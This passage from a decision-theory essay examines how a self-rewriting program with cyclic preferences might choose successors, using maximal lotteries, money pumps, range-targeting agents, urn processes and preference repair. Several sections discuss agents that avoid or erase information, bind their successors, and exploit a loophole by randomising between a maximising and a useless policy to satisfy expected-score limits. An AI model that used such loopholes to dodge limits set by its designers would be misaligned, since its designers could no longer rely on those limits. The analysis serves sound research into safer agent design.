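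The program could likewise distinguish "B by the draw" from "B by choice". Gustafsson allows two outcomes to count as different only if an agent may rationally prefer one to the other. The mother has a reason for such a preference, because the children have claims to equal treatment. A, B and C don't yet exist, and the program may care only about which of them it becomes. If it does care how it becomes B, the two outcomes are separate options, and it should have included both in its table of strengths before calculating the lottery.

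The program could also resolve to keep whichever successor the draw gives. Gustafsson objects that this means acting against its preference at the moment of choice. The program drew lots because, whichever successor it might pick, it preferred another. After the draw, its alternatives are B and A, and its reason for drawing lots doesn't make B any better than A.

One defence of sticking to plans relies on a distinction between two standards. An agent may aim for what it most prefers among the options still open, which here means taking A, or for what it most preferred among the options open at the start, which means keeping B. According to Gustafsson, the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that a money-pump argument needs both standards, although they conflict for exactly the agents that the argument is meant to criticise. Gustafsson answers that this conflict makes those agents irrational,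 since expected-utility maximisers never face it.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability (2018)* argues that if an agent values an uncertain prospect in its own right, and not only for what it may lead to, its later behaviour doesn't show that it is irrational. This helps someone who prefers a fair toss to both of its results. It helps the program less, because the program is indifferent between the maximal lottery and B. If it kept B out of respect for the lottery, it would be doing so without ever having preferred the lottery to B.

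The program can also make the result final by changing its preferences so that it no longer wants A, or by making itself unable to switch. Gustafsson accepts that either would stop the exploiter. But he says that if an agent has to give up its cyclic preferences to avoid paying, the argument against those preferences has succeeded. And if it can make itself unable to switch, he says we should count this as a further option, which may have drawbacks of its own. People seldom have such a reliable way to bind themselves, but a program that can rewrite itself would ordinarily have both options.

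### A successor with preferences of its own

In all of Gustafsson's pumps, the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. He relies on this in his reply to the philosopher Brian Hedden, who compares the stages of one agent's life to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does what is best by their own preferences, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, yet we don't call either of them irrational. Gustafsson answers that the players want different things, whereas the stages of his agent all have the same preferences. This answer doesn't work when the stages are a program and a successor with different preferences. What happens after the rewriting then depends on the successor's preferences.

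If B keeps the program's cyclic preferences, it prefers A to itself and can become A, which prefers C, which prefers B, so the rewriting doesn't settle on a successor. *Closest stable alternative preferences* describes an "unlosing" agent that remembers its past decisions and departs from its preferences whenever following them would make it lose something for no gain. A successor with such a memory could stop before completing the cycle, but where it stopped would depend on where it started and what others offered it. The post also suggests that an agent make a single choice among all the ways it might behave from then on. A program that includes random policies in that choice could pick the maximal lottery together with a rule for what to do afterwards, but it would still need some way to make its successors follow the rule.

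The program can adjust for later changes if it knows how many will follow. Suppose it knows that its successor will rewrite itself exactly once more. Becoming A then means ending up as C, becoming B means ending up as A, and becoming C means ending up as B. The program should therefore draw A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. After the second rewriting, the chances are 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C, as in the maximal lottery. Without a limit on the number of changes, it can't make this adjustment.

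A comment on *a confusion about preference orderings* suggests that an agent content to go from A to B to C and around again forever may simply like that history of the world, even if each round costs money. Its preferences among whole histories could then contain no cycle. In that case, the program's options were badly described, and it should have compared "settle as A" with "keep changing" from the start.

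If B ranks itself first, it will refuse to become A at any price. An exploiter who waits until after the rewriting then has nothing to sell, so the program need not pay £1 beforehand. The draw is final, and the program doesn't have to act against its preferences to keep it that way, because after the rewriting no one still prefers A to B. The program also has a reason to choose successors that rank themselves first. A draw among them gives the maximal lottery as the final result, while a draw among successors that keep changing can at best tie with it. If rewriting has any drawback, the program will prefer to avoid the extra changes.

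But this kind of stability is not a reason to use the lottery, because successors that rank themselves first make any choice stable. B would still prefer itself if the program had chosen it alphabetically or by mistake, and so would A or C in its place. The case for the maximal lottery still depends on the program's preferences before the draw.

A third kind of successor may be content with itself but unable to stop others from undoing the change. Suppose that operators keep a backup and can restore the original program, which then draws again. If they restore it equally often whatever the result, for example because of hardware failures, the chances of ending up as A, B or C stay the same. If they always restore it after A, the program ends up as B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. The original program would prefer B for certain to this lottery, with strength 1/2. The operators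 have in effect removed A from the options, and B beats C, so a program that knew they would do this would choose B without drawing.

If the operators reject A only half the time, the program can compensate by drawing A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. A survives half of its draws, so the chances that a round produces a lasting change to A, B or C are 1/4, 3/8 and 1/8. These are in the same ratio as 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, so those are the final chances. To calculate the right lottery, the program has to know how its successors and its operators will behave after the draw.

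### Staying as it is

The program may also decide not to change. The following example is a new calculation, not a result from the literature. Suppose the menu is S, A and B, where S is the option "stay as I am". The program prefers S to A, A to B and B to S, each with strength 1. The maximal lottery gives each option probability 1/3.

If the draw gives A or B, the program turns into something else. If it gives S, the program stays as it is, with the same three options and the same preference for B over S. It is indifferent between S and another draw, so it may as well draw again.

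If the program redraws every time it gets S, it draws one and a half times on average and ends up as A or B with probability 1/2 each. This lottery scores −1/2 against A, so the program would prefer to become A for certain. If it redraws at most once, S has probability 1/9 and A and B have 4/9 each, and the lottery still loses to A, with a score of 1/9 − 4/9 = −1/3.

Changing the probabilities wouldn't help. If the program redraws whenever it gets S, it can only end up as A or B, unless S is the only possible result. A beats B, but the program would rather stay as it is than become A. The problem is that S means "stay for good" in the table of strengths, while a program that can redraw can only stay for now.

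To stay for good, the program would have to remove its ability to rewrite itself, which is also a modification. If S stands for this locked version, and A and B don't reconsider either, the even draw is final. The program might value the locked version less than its present self, because the locked version couldn't correct its mistakes. That would change the preference strengths, and so the lottery.

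A deadline would also make S final. At the last opportunity, the program would draw A, B or S with probability 1/3 each, and drawing S would mean staying for good. At the opportunity before that, it could become A, become B, or wait for the final draw. The final draw ties with both A and B, so the program can wait if waiting is free. If waiting costs even a penny, A beats both B and waiting, so the program becomes A at once. It does so even though it prefers S to A, because it can't yet choose to stay for good.

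## An agent that must keep its expected score within a range

An agent's choices can be cyclic even if its preferences are not. Stuart Armstrong gave an example in his 2017 post *Agents that don't become maximisers*, which disputes the claim that almost any self-modifying agent will turn itself into an expected-utility maximiser. His agent wants its expected score to be strictly between 4 and 6. It considers all expected scores in that range equally good and all others equally bad.

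Armstrong's agent is content with a coin toss between scores of 0 and 10, because the expected score is 5, which is within its range of 4 to 6. An agent that wanted its actual score to be in that range would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, with a utility of 1 for scores in the range and 0 for all others. It would see no value in the toss, since both possible scores are outside the range.

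### Eight policies

The agent has three actions, which score 0, 5 and 10. Chance removes one of them, each with probability 1/3, and the agent chooses between the other two. A *policy* fixes what it will choose from each of the three possible menus, so there are eight deterministic policies:

| From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 10 and 0 | Order, best first | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
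| 0 | 5 | 10 | cyclic | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cyclic | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0, 5, 10 | 5/3 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 10/3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5, 0, 10 | 10/3 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5, 10, 0 | 20/3 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10, 0, 5 | 20/3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10, 5, 0 | 25/3 |

Only the two cyclic policies keep the expected score within the range. Each of the other six differs from one of them in a single choice, and that difference moves the expected score by at least 5/3, which is enough to take it out of the range.

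Choosing at random from every menu also gives an expected score of 5, so the random policy succeeds even though six of the eight deterministic policies fail. An expected-utility maximiser could not rank the policies this way. The random policy is an even mixture of the eight deterministic ones, so its expected utility is their average, and it can be a best policy only if all eight are equally good.

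The policy in the last row, which maximises the score, overshoots the range. A *satisficer* avoids this problem because it is content with any expected score above some threshold, so it can always reach a feasible threshold by maximising. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes a game-show contestant who wants an expected nine paperclips. She gets eight if she loses a coin toss, and if she wins she may take nine or hold out for ten. She knows she would settle for nine, so her expected total is 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect nine, so she turns herself into a maximiser.

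An upper limit blocks this step only if maximising would exceed it. In a companion post, *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, the agent picks one of two scores that chance has drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Picking at random gives 1/2 on average, and always picking the higher score gives 2/3. If the permitted range is a narrow band around 2/3, the agent has to behave almost exactly like a maximiser. If the band is around 1/2, random picking will do. The post also describes a policy of taking the higher score when both exceed 1/2 and picking at random otherwise, which matches no natural utility function. (Its expected score is 25/48, not 19/48 as the post has it.)

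### Waiting, or binding itself in advance

An agent is stable under self-modification if it has no reason to replace its own way of deciding. Suppose Armstrong's agent waits to see which action has been removed before it chooses. It takes 5 if 5 is still available, and tosses a coin if only 0 and 10 are left. Its expected score is then 5 on every menu, and therefore 5 overall. Armstrong calls the agent stable because it would have gained nothing by committing to a plan beforehand.

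He adds that the stability results from the particular numbers chosen. With actions worth 0, 4 and 11, the two cyclic policies still average 5 and the six orderly ones still miss the range. But if chance removes 11, the agent has to choose between 0 and 4, so its expected score cannot exceed 4. It will fail on this menu whatever it does, so it has no reason to take 4 rather than 0. If it takes 0, it also fails overall, because its expected scores on the other two menus will be below 6 and the average over all three will be below (0 + 6 + 6)/3 = 4.

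Before the removal, the agent can foresee this and wants to constrain its later choices. It could commit to one of the cyclic policies, or just to taking 4 from the menu of 0 and 4. A commenter under the post calls the design "highly unstable" and expects that it would usually turn itself into something else very quickly. The example counts against the claim that self-modifying agents become maximisers, but it doesn't show that agents of this kind stay as they are.

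### No circle in the ranking

An agent that follows the first policy takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which looks like the program's circle. But its ranking of lotteries is transitive and has only two levels, in the range and out of it. If all three actions were available, it could take 5 without drawing lots. It would also take 5 if 0 and 5 were the only actions it could ever have faced. Under the first policy, it takes 0 over 5 only because of what it would have done if offered either of the other two pairs.

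No table of strengths φ can represent this ranking. The agent prefers 5 to both 0 and 10, so Fishburn's convexity condition would require it to prefer 5 to every mixture of 0 and 10. But the agent ranks an even mixture of the two equal to 5. The coin toss is therefore not a maximal lottery. It ties with many other lotteries at the top of an orderly ranking, including any mixture of 0 and 10 that gives 10 a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

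The two agents also draw lots in opposite situations. The program takes A when A and B are the only options, and draws lots only when a third option creates a cycle. Armstrong's agent draws lots when only 0 and 10 are available, and would not need to if the third option returned. The program is indifferent between its lottery and each possible result, but Armstrong's agent strictly prefers the toss to both 0 and 10. In this respect, Armstrong's agent is more like the students who paid for a coin flip.

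Here too, combining parts of two best plans may not produce a best plan, an oddity that troubled Gul and Lantto. Both cyclic policies are best plans, but if the agent takes its choice between 0 and 5 from the first and its other choices from the second, its expected score falls to 10/3.

### Once the result is known

Suppose the agent has only the options scoring 0 and 10 left, and a coin toss selects 0. Before it acts, its expected score is 0 if it follows the coin and 10 if it doesn't, and both are outside the range. Only another toss would bring the expected score back to 5, and the result of that toss would push it out again. The program is in a similar position after drawing B, except that for the program another draw is only as good as B, while A is better.

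An exploiter could take points from Armstrong's agent for each new toss, but a money pump is an objection only if the agent would rather have kept what it lost, and this agent wouldn't mind. If it lost half a point per toss, it would be down 4.5 points after nine tosses. It could then take 10 outright and be content with a net score of 5.5.

The agent could stop redrawing by judging its whole plan from before the draw, as Machina recommends. In *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024) build something like this into an agent that aims to make an expected total equal a given number and replaces its target after each draw. In their example, the agent wants an expected 2.5 apples. It can stay at home and get none, or walk to a market that sells them in packs of three, where it will buy one or two packs. It walks with probability 5/6 and stays at home with probability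 1/6. Its target then becomes 3 if it walks and 0 if it stays. This meets the original goal in expectation, since 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. An agent that has drawn "stay at home" has no reason to draw again, because its target is now 0.

Chance events outside the agent's control work the same way. Say a bus reaches the market in time with probability 2/3. An agent that takes it aims for 3.75 apples if the bus is on time and none if it isn't, which again averages 2.5. Heitzig and colleagues prove that this procedure always meets the original target if the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could achieve and the agent's model of the world is accurate. The agent has to remember its current target, because the same situation can call for different actions after different draws.

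### Reasons not to know

The agent can also keep its expected score at 5 by never learning how the coin landed. Armstrong notes that information can't hurt an agent that can modify itself first, because it can make itself ignore the information. An agent that can't modify itself in time may give something up to avoid learning a fact, or may want to forget one it already knows. If it has learned each action's score, it might erase that knowledge so that its successor will be inclined to choose at random.

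A commenter gives the example of an agent that wants its belief in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. If a video tape would settle the matter, the agent does well not to watch it. If its belief is 0.3, it can't expect evidence to raise that figure on average, but it can choose evidence that might move its belief into the range. For example, hearing a vague description of the tape from an unreliable witness might give the agent a 20% chance of ending up at 0.5 and an 80% chance of ending up at 0.25, which still averages 0.3.

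Other agents can also be averse to information. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, showed that anyone who violates the independence condition of expected utility will sometimes decline free information if they can't fix their later choice in advance. To apply his argument to Armstrong's agent, suppose a fair coin is about to land. On tails the agent scores 10, and on heads it scores 0 or 5, whichever it chooses. If it has to choose before seeing the coin, it chooses 0, because that gives an expected score of 5, while choosing 5 would give one of 7.5. If it saw heads first, it would choose 5. Looking at the coin would therefore give it an expected score of 7.5, so it declines to look.

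The program would decline too. Suppose a coin toss gives it C on tails and a choice of A or B on heads. It prefers an even chance of B and C to an even chance of A and C, but it would take A if it saw heads. Wakker assumes transitive preferences, but this step of the argument doesn't need that assumption.

Wakker counts this against such agents, because he thinks free information should always be welcome under a good theory of choice. He concedes that his argument may look circular, since he sets aside other reasons for not wanting to know, such as avoiding responsibility, by requiring the description of the options to include them. A reply, *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* (1991), shows that complete information never harms an agent that satisfies a weak dominance axiom, even if the agent violates independence. This result doesn't help Armstrong's agent, which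 is better off not looking at the coin even though the coin settles everything it is uncertain about.

Not knowing which successor was drawn protects the program from Gustafsson's exploiter who waits for the draw and then offers a swap for £2. If a machine makes the draw and installs the successor without revealing it, the program can compare only whole lotteries. With equal strengths, the swaps would give it the same lottery minus £2, so it refuses them. If it expected the exploiter to come, it would pay £1 to keep the result secret, and the secret would have to last only until the rewriting was complete.

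Armstrong's companion post mentions a variant of the agent that has even more reason to avoid information because its permitted range has a gap. Suppose expected scores from 1 to 3 and from 7 to 9 are acceptable, and the agent will face one of two equally likely menus. If it learns which, it may settle for 2 on one menu and 8 on the other, both acceptable. But before it learns, its expected score is 5, which is unacceptable. This can't happen with an unbroken range, because an average of numbers between 4 and 6 also lies between 4 and 6. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend the apple-buying method to several quantities at once, such as apples, oranges and money spent, and require the set of acceptable totals to be convex, which rules out gaps.

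### Mixing an extreme policy with a useless one

The range is meant to exclude policies that push a score as high as possible, because they are likely to have dangerous side effects that the designers didn't foresee. Satisficers were also meant to avoid such policies, but nothing stops a satisficer from following one. The range's upper limit excludes the extreme policy itself, but Armstrong objects that his own design still permits a random mix of an extreme policy and a useless one.

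An agent can meet any feasible target for its expected score by following the maximising policy with some probability and the minimising policy otherwise. Heitzig and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to restore the Earth's climate to its pre-industrial state and measures success by mean temperature. It might draw lots between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The agent they propose chooses between intermediate actions where it can, though it may still have to go to an extreme if the actions it has picked leave no other way of meeting the target.

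One of Armstrong's commenters suggests limiting the variance of the score as well as its expected value. An even toss between 0 and 10 has a variance of 25, and taking 5 has none, so a strict limit would exclude the toss. It would also leave the agent with no acceptable choice when 5 is unavailable. Another commenter worries that the agent would gather resources and intelligence without limit to become slightly more certain of staying in the range. The reply is that the agent doesn't need to do this, since a 90% chance of scoring 1 and a 10% chance of scoring 0 already puts the expected score between 0.8 and 1. The agent could still do so, however, if it added enough deliberate inefficiency.

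The same loophole exists when the agent chooses a successor. With actions worth 0, 5 and 10, a successor that maximises the score has an expected score of 25/3, and one that minimises it has an expected score of 5/3. Both are outside the range, but a fair coin toss between them has an expected score of 5, which is within it. Armstrong's agent would therefore never choose to become a maximiser for certain, but it could accept a coin toss that gives it a 50% chance of becoming one.

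## Options competing in repeated pairwise comparisons

The program needed a complete table of strengths and some arithmetic to find a maximal lottery on the 1-2-3 menu. The same probabilities can arise without either, as shares of a population whose members repeatedly compete in pairs. *A natural adaptive process for collective decision-making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2024) describes such a process with an urn full of balls.

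### The urn

Each ball carries the label of one option, and the urn may start with any mixture of labels. Every round then goes as follows:

1. A random voter draws two balls at random.
2. The voter picks the option they prefer of the two, and it becomes the winner of the round.
3. The voter changes the label on the losing ball to the winner's and puts both balls back.
4. Once in a while, someone draws a single ball and gives it a random label. The probability of this is the *mutation rate*, r.

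The program can use its twelve tests as the voters. On those tests, A beats B by seven to five, B beats C by eight to four, and C beats A by nine to three. If the two balls are labeled A and B, the program runs one test at random. With probability 7/12 the B ball becomes an A, and with probability 5/12 the A ball becomes a B. The program never has to run every test on every pair or add up margins.

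The urn approaches probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 only if the comparisons sometimes go against the program's overall preference. If the program followed that preference every time, Brandl and Brandt's result would still apply, because it also covers a single voter with cyclic preferences. But the urn would approach equal probabilities for the three options, the same result as counting only which option is preferred in each pair.

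Brandl and Brandt see several practical advantages in the process. Voters never have to rank all the options, and a voter who cares only about the current round has no reason to misreport a preference. Voters can also join, leave or change their minds, because the process works from any starting mixture and keeps adjusting to slow changes. One of their examples is a radio station whose listeners choose between two songs at a time. Each round produces a decision, and a bad one lasts only a few minutes.

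### Why the shares approach a maximal lottery

Let a, b and c be the shares of balls labelled A, B and C, and leave mutations aside for now. A round pairs A with B with probability 2ab. A wins seven times out of twelve and loses five, so it gains 1/6 of a ball on average from each such meeting. Against C, it loses half a ball on average. The expected change in the number of A balls per round is therefore

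2a(b/6 − c/2).

The expression in brackets is A's expected margin against a ball drawn from the urn, with margins measured as fractions of the twelve tests. An option gains balls when it beats the current mixture on average and loses them when the mixture beats it. When the shares are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, every option ties with the mixture (for A, b/6 and c/2 are both 1/12), so no option tends to gain or lose balls.

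The relabelling is essential. If the urn always kept an even mixture and the program only counted the winners, A would win 30% of the rounds, while B and C would each win about 35%.

The urn might never reach its balance point, however. With infinitely many balls and no mutations, the shares would circle the maximal lottery forever. On this menu, a²b³c would stay constant, and since it is highest at the maximal lottery, an urn that started anywhere else would never get there. In a finite urn, chance also shifts the shares until every ball has the same label, and without mutations the other labels can't come back.

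Mutations solve both problems. They restore lost labels, and they add proportionally more balls to rare labels than to common ones, which damps the circling. Brandl and Brandt prove that with infinitely many balls and any positive mutation rate, the shares converge to the same balance point from every starting mixture. This point approaches a maximal lottery as the mutation rate shrinks to zero, but it is not exactly one at positive rates because mutations pull the shares towards an even mixture.

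The last step of the proof extends this to a finite urn. Over a limited time, a large urn probably stays close to the path an infinite one would take, but eventually the two drift apart. Brandl and Brandt therefore divide time into equal intervals and, at the start of each, restart the infinite urn from the finite urn's current state. If the intervals are long enough, the infinite urn spends most of each one near the balance point, and in most intervals the finite urn stays close to the infinite one.

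### What converges, and how fast

The theorem has two tolerances. One, δ, is how far the shares may be from a maximal lottery, adding up the differences for all the options. The other, τ, is the fraction of rounds in which they may be further away than that. For any positive δ and τ, every sufficiently small mutation rate has a minimum number of balls that makes the following true from any starting mixture:

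- **Shares.** With probability 1, the shares are within δ of a particular maximal lottery in at least a fraction 1 − τ of all rounds in the long run.
- **Speed.** After n rounds, the probability that the shares are within δ is at least 1 − τ − e^(−Cn), rounding Cn down to a whole number, for some positive constant C.

The average of the shares over all rounds so far and the frequencies with which the options win both converge, with probability 1, to a lottery as close to a maximal one as we like. The shares themselves repeatedly move away from the maximal lottery and return to it.

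The mutation rate has to be chosen before the number of balls. If mutations are too rare for the size of the urn, all the balls in the urn have the same label most of the time.

An exponential rate can also be slow, because C can be small, and Brandl and Brandt give no general value for it. They acknowledge that a good approximation may take a very large urn and an excessive number of rounds.

Simulations give more encouraging results. In one, 900 voters chose among three options, one of which beat each of the others by two to one. The urn had 50 balls and a mutation rate of 2%. After 177 rounds, when only 160 of the voters had compared any options, at least 90% of the balls had the winner's label. The share fell below 90% in only three of the remaining rounds up to the thousandth.

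The process takes longer when preferences form a cycle. Brandt simulated a menu equivalent to the program's, in which C always beats A, B beats C five times out of six, and A beats B two times out of three. He used 3,000 balls, all initially labelled C, and ran 300,000 rounds with a mutation rate of 2%. The shares approached the maximal lottery, which corresponds to 1,000 balls labelled A, 1,500 labelled B and 500 labelled C. For an infinite urn at this mutation rate, each label's share at the balance point is within one percentage point of its share in the maximal lottery.

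Individual balls never stop changing labels. When the shares equal the maximal lottery, two random balls have different labels with probability 11/18, so about 61% of rounds change a label. In an urn like Brandt's, each ball would change labels about 60 times in 300,000 rounds, while the totals would hardly move.

### Comparing two options or three

Adding balls instead of relabelling them makes a large difference. In *Reinforcement learning from comparisons*, Laslier and Laslier (2018) study an urn that grows by one ball per round. Their model has no mutations and counts only the direction of each preference, so a given pair of options always has the same winner.

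In the simpler version, each round consists of drawing two balls, putting them back and adding another ball with the winner's label. The shares of options outside the support of the maximal lottery shrink to zero, so the process identifies which options should have a positive probability. But the shares of the remaining options may never converge to the lottery's probabilities. Laslier and Laslier prove that if no option beats all the others, the shares have a positive probability of not converging. That probability is 1 if there is more than one option and all of them are in the support of a maximal lottery.

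The alternative is to draw three balls, compare the first two, compare the winner with the third, and add a ball with the final winner's label to the urn. The shares then converge to the maximal lottery with probability 1, for any menu and any starting urn.

A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A shows why the third ball helps. If a, b and c are the options' shares of the urn, drawing two balls makes A the next winner with probability a² + 2ab, which equals a(1 + b − c). The shares of A, B and C therefore tend to grow at relative rates proportional to b − c, c − a and a − b. These rates add up to zero, so the product abc has no tendency to rise or fall. The product is highest when each share is 1/3, so an urn with unequal shares circles around that point instead of moving towards it.

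With three balls, the three growth rates add up to

(3(a² + b² + c²) − 1)/2,

which is positive unless the shares are equal. The product abc therefore tends to rise until each option has a share of 1/3.

The third ball corrects for the urn's tendency to overshoot. If there are many A balls, C does well and becomes more common, but it keeps spreading for some time after B has become the better option. The third ball faces the winner of the first two, which is an option about to become more common. This favors options that do well against the urn's next mixture as well as its present one.

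Averaging the shares over time doesn't make the two-ball version converge. Each new ball changes the shares of a large urn less than the last, so each cycle of the shares takes much longer than the one before. A rough calculation for shares near 1/3 suggests that the urn must grow more than 50,000-fold per cycle. The most recent part of the latest cycle then dominates any average. A longer version of Brandl and Brandt's paper, *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), confirms that the average doesn't converge. Their own urn works with pairs because its size is fixed and mutations damp the cycling.

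Ecologists and physicists have studied very similar processes. Stefano Allesina and Jonathan Levine simulated 25,000 individuals in which the stronger species of each random pair replaced the weaker, and the species' shares oscillated around the maximal lottery. Their model has no mutations, so all species but one would eventually die out. Jacopo Grilli and colleagues later adapted Laslier and Laslier's three-way comparison to a population of fixed size. With this comparison, the shares converge if the population is infinite, and species can coexist for longer if it is finite. It is uncertain how often nature works like this, because competitors in many natural communities form a hierarchy instead of a circle, as *Competitive hierarchies in bryozoan assemblages mitigate network instability* points out. In physics, Knebel, Weber and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary games of condensates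 in coupled birth-death processes*, found the same equation in a system of bosons, a kind of quantum particle, that exchanges energy with its surroundings. The particles gather in the states that have positive probability in the maximal lottery, and the other states empty out. The equation goes back to Vito Volterra's work on predators and prey, and it also describes some chemical reactions and oscillations in plasmas.

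### An agent that is one thing at a time

Unlike an urn, which can hold many options at once, a program that rewrites itself is only one successor at any moment. Suppose it keeps the same cyclic preferences whatever it becomes, and switches to each successor it prefers to its current one at a rate equal to the strength of that preference. The following calculation is new.

As A, the program switches to C at rate 3, so it stays A for 1/3 of a unit of time on average. As C, it switches to B at rate 2 and stays C for 1/2. As B, it switches to A at rate 1 and stays B for a whole unit. One trip around the circle takes 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 11/6 units on average. The program therefore spends these fractions of its time as each successor:

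- A: (1/3) ÷ (11/6) = 2/11
- B: 1 ÷ (11/6) = 6/11
- C: (1/2) ÷ (11/6) = 3/11

The maximal lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The program is A, B and C with frequencies 2/11, 6/11 and 3/11, so it is A much less often than under the lottery, and C much more often. Treated as a lottery, these frequencies score 2/11 − 6/11 = −4/11 against B, so by its own standards the program would rather be B for certain than have these chances.

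We can see where the difference comes from by comparing the traffic around the circle. In the long run, the program must leave each successor as often as it arrives there, so

3a = 2c = b.

When an urn is in balance, the same number of balls must also pass along each side of the circle. But an A ball can only become a C by meeting a C, so the number that do so depends on both shares. The condition for the urn is

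3ac = 2bc = ab,

and its solution is the maximal lottery. A rare option in an urn has few chances to win. The single program switches from A to C at the same rate however rarely it has been C before.

When three possible successors form a preference cycle, each successor's share of the program's time is inversely proportional to the strength of the preference that makes the program leave it. Its probability in the maximal lottery is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. The time shares therefore match the lottery probabilities only if all three preferences are equally strong.

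The program could reproduce the maximal lottery by considering alternatives at different rates. If it considered A, B and C in the proportions 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and then switched in proportion to its strength of preference, it would spend those same fractions of its time as A, B and C. Laslier and Laslier prove the corresponding result for an agent that uses only which option it prefers, not how strongly, and compares its current option with one random challenger at a time. However, the program would need the maximal lottery in advance to set these rates.

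An urn with extremely rare mutations behaves more like the single program than like an ordinary urn. Suppose the program's urn is large and every ball is labelled A. A new B ball almost certainly disappears, because A usually beats it. A new C ball wins three times as often as it loses, and by the standard formula for such contests, it takes over the urn with probability 1 − 3/9 = 2/3. A new B ball takes over an urn full of C with probability 1 − 4/8 = 1/2, and a new A ball takes over an urn full of B with probability 1 − 5/7 = 2/7. The time the urn spends full of each label is inversely proportional to the chance that a new ball's label replaces it. This gives 3/14 for A, 1/2 for B and 2/7 for C. If the margins were much smaller but still in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, the shares would approach 2/11, 6/11 and 3/11.

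### What a long-run share is evidence of

The same twelve tests, or strengths in the same ratio, can therefore produce very different shares:

| Process | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large urn with a small mutation rate | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Large urn with extremely rare mutations | 21% | 50% | 29% |
| One program that keeps switching | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| Winners from an urn that always stays even | 30% | 35% | 35% |

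All of these can be predicted from the preferences together with the process, but none from the preferences alone. Someone who saw a program spend 2/11 of its time as A, 6/11 as B and 3/11 as C, and assumed that these shares were a maximal lottery, would infer strengths of 3 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 6 for C over A, instead of the true strengths of 1, 2 and 3.

The switching program becomes B exactly as often as it becomes A or C, once per trip around the circle. B has the largest share because the preference for A over B is the weakest of the three, so the program takes longest to switch from B to A. B's larger share is therefore not evidence that the program favours it.

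The long-run shares aren't evidence of cyclic preferences. A program could have the same shares if it followed a timetable, drew a new successor every morning with probabilities 2/11, 6/11 and 3/11, or went around the cycle in the opposite direction and stayed at each option as long as the switching program does. To detect cyclic preferences, an observer would have to record the order of the changes. The switching program always goes from A to C to B and back to A, whereas a program with daily draws would move in both directions.

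A steady share does not mean that anything has settled. Knebel and colleagues write of their particles that "the system never comes to rest", although the preferences between states usually determine the long-run averages exactly. After a thousand units of time, the switching program has gone around the circle about 545 times and switched about 1,636 times, and it is no closer to a decision than it was at the start. If each switch cost £1, as in a money pump, it would have paid about £1,636.

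A program that will rewrite itself only once can still use the urn by simulating it in memory and, after enough rounds, drawing one ball to decide its successor. Each option's chance of being chosen is then close to its probability in the maximal lottery, even though the program never computed the strengths. But the simulation doesn't stop the program from reconsidering after the draw.

If the program really does keep switching, the long-run share of time it spends as each option equals its probability of ending up as that option only if someone stops it at a random moment. An operator who prefers C and can see the program's current option can wait until it is C and then stop it. The wait averages less than two units of time, and the program is certain to end up as C, although it spends only 3/11 of its time as C.

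## Repairing the preferences instead of drawing lots

A program that draws lots keeps its cyclic preferences, so it still has a reason to reject whatever it draws. It could instead edit its preferences just enough to remove the cycle, then choose using the edited version. The LessWrong author niplav has worked out two ways to do this. Both aim to produce preferences that fit ordinary expected utility theory. niplav adopts this standard without taking a strong position on whether it is right, and gives a 57% chance that some better theory will replace it.

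### Changing the fewest comparisons

The first method looks for the ranking that differs from the agent's preferences in the fewest comparisons. In the program's circle, reversing any one preference is enough:

- Reversing A over B gives the ranking B, C, A.
- Reversing B over C gives C, A, B.
- Reversing C over A gives A, B, C.

The other three rankings each need two reversals, so the three that need only one tie for closest. Larger menus can have far more ties. Suppose thirty successors form ten circles of three, and the program prefers everything in the first circle to everything in the second, and so on. Each circle can be broken in three ways, so 3^10 = 59,049 rankings tie for closest. Finding even one of the closest rankings is *NP-hard* in general, so no known method stays fast as menus grow.

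The program can break the tie by dropping its weakest preference. On the 1-2-3 menu, that is A over B, and dropping it leaves the ranking B, C, A. The program would then become B, which is also the most probable result of the maximal lottery. The two results don't always match, as the menu with strengths 1, 3 and 2 showed.

Adding near-copies of an option can change which preference the repair reverses. Suppose the program adds A′, a slightly worse variant of A that compares with B and C exactly as A does. Reversing A over B now means reversing two preferences, and so does reversing C over A, but reversing B over C still means reversing only one. If the program reverses as few preferences as possible, it therefore puts C first. If it instead minimizes the total strength of the preferences it reverses, one copy of A produces a tie between reversing A over B and reversing B over C, and a second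 copy puts C first. Under the maximal lottery, copies of A would only divide A's share of the probability.

### Splitting the strengths in two

niplav's second method comes from Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, who wanted to rank things like films when most viewers have rated only a few of them. Their method, a form of *Hodge decomposition*, splits a table of strengths into a ranking and a circular remainder. In the ranking, each option has a score, and the strength of x over y is the difference between their scores. The remainder favours no option overall. The method chooses the scores that make the sum of the squared remainders as small as possible.

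If the agent has compared every pair, an option's score is its average strength against everything on the menu, including itself. On the 1-2-3 menu, A scores (0 + 1 − 3)/3 = −2/3, B scores (−1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1/3, and C scores (3 − 2 + 0)/3 = 1/3. The strengths then split as follows:

| | Original strength | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
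| C over A | 3 | 1 | 2 |

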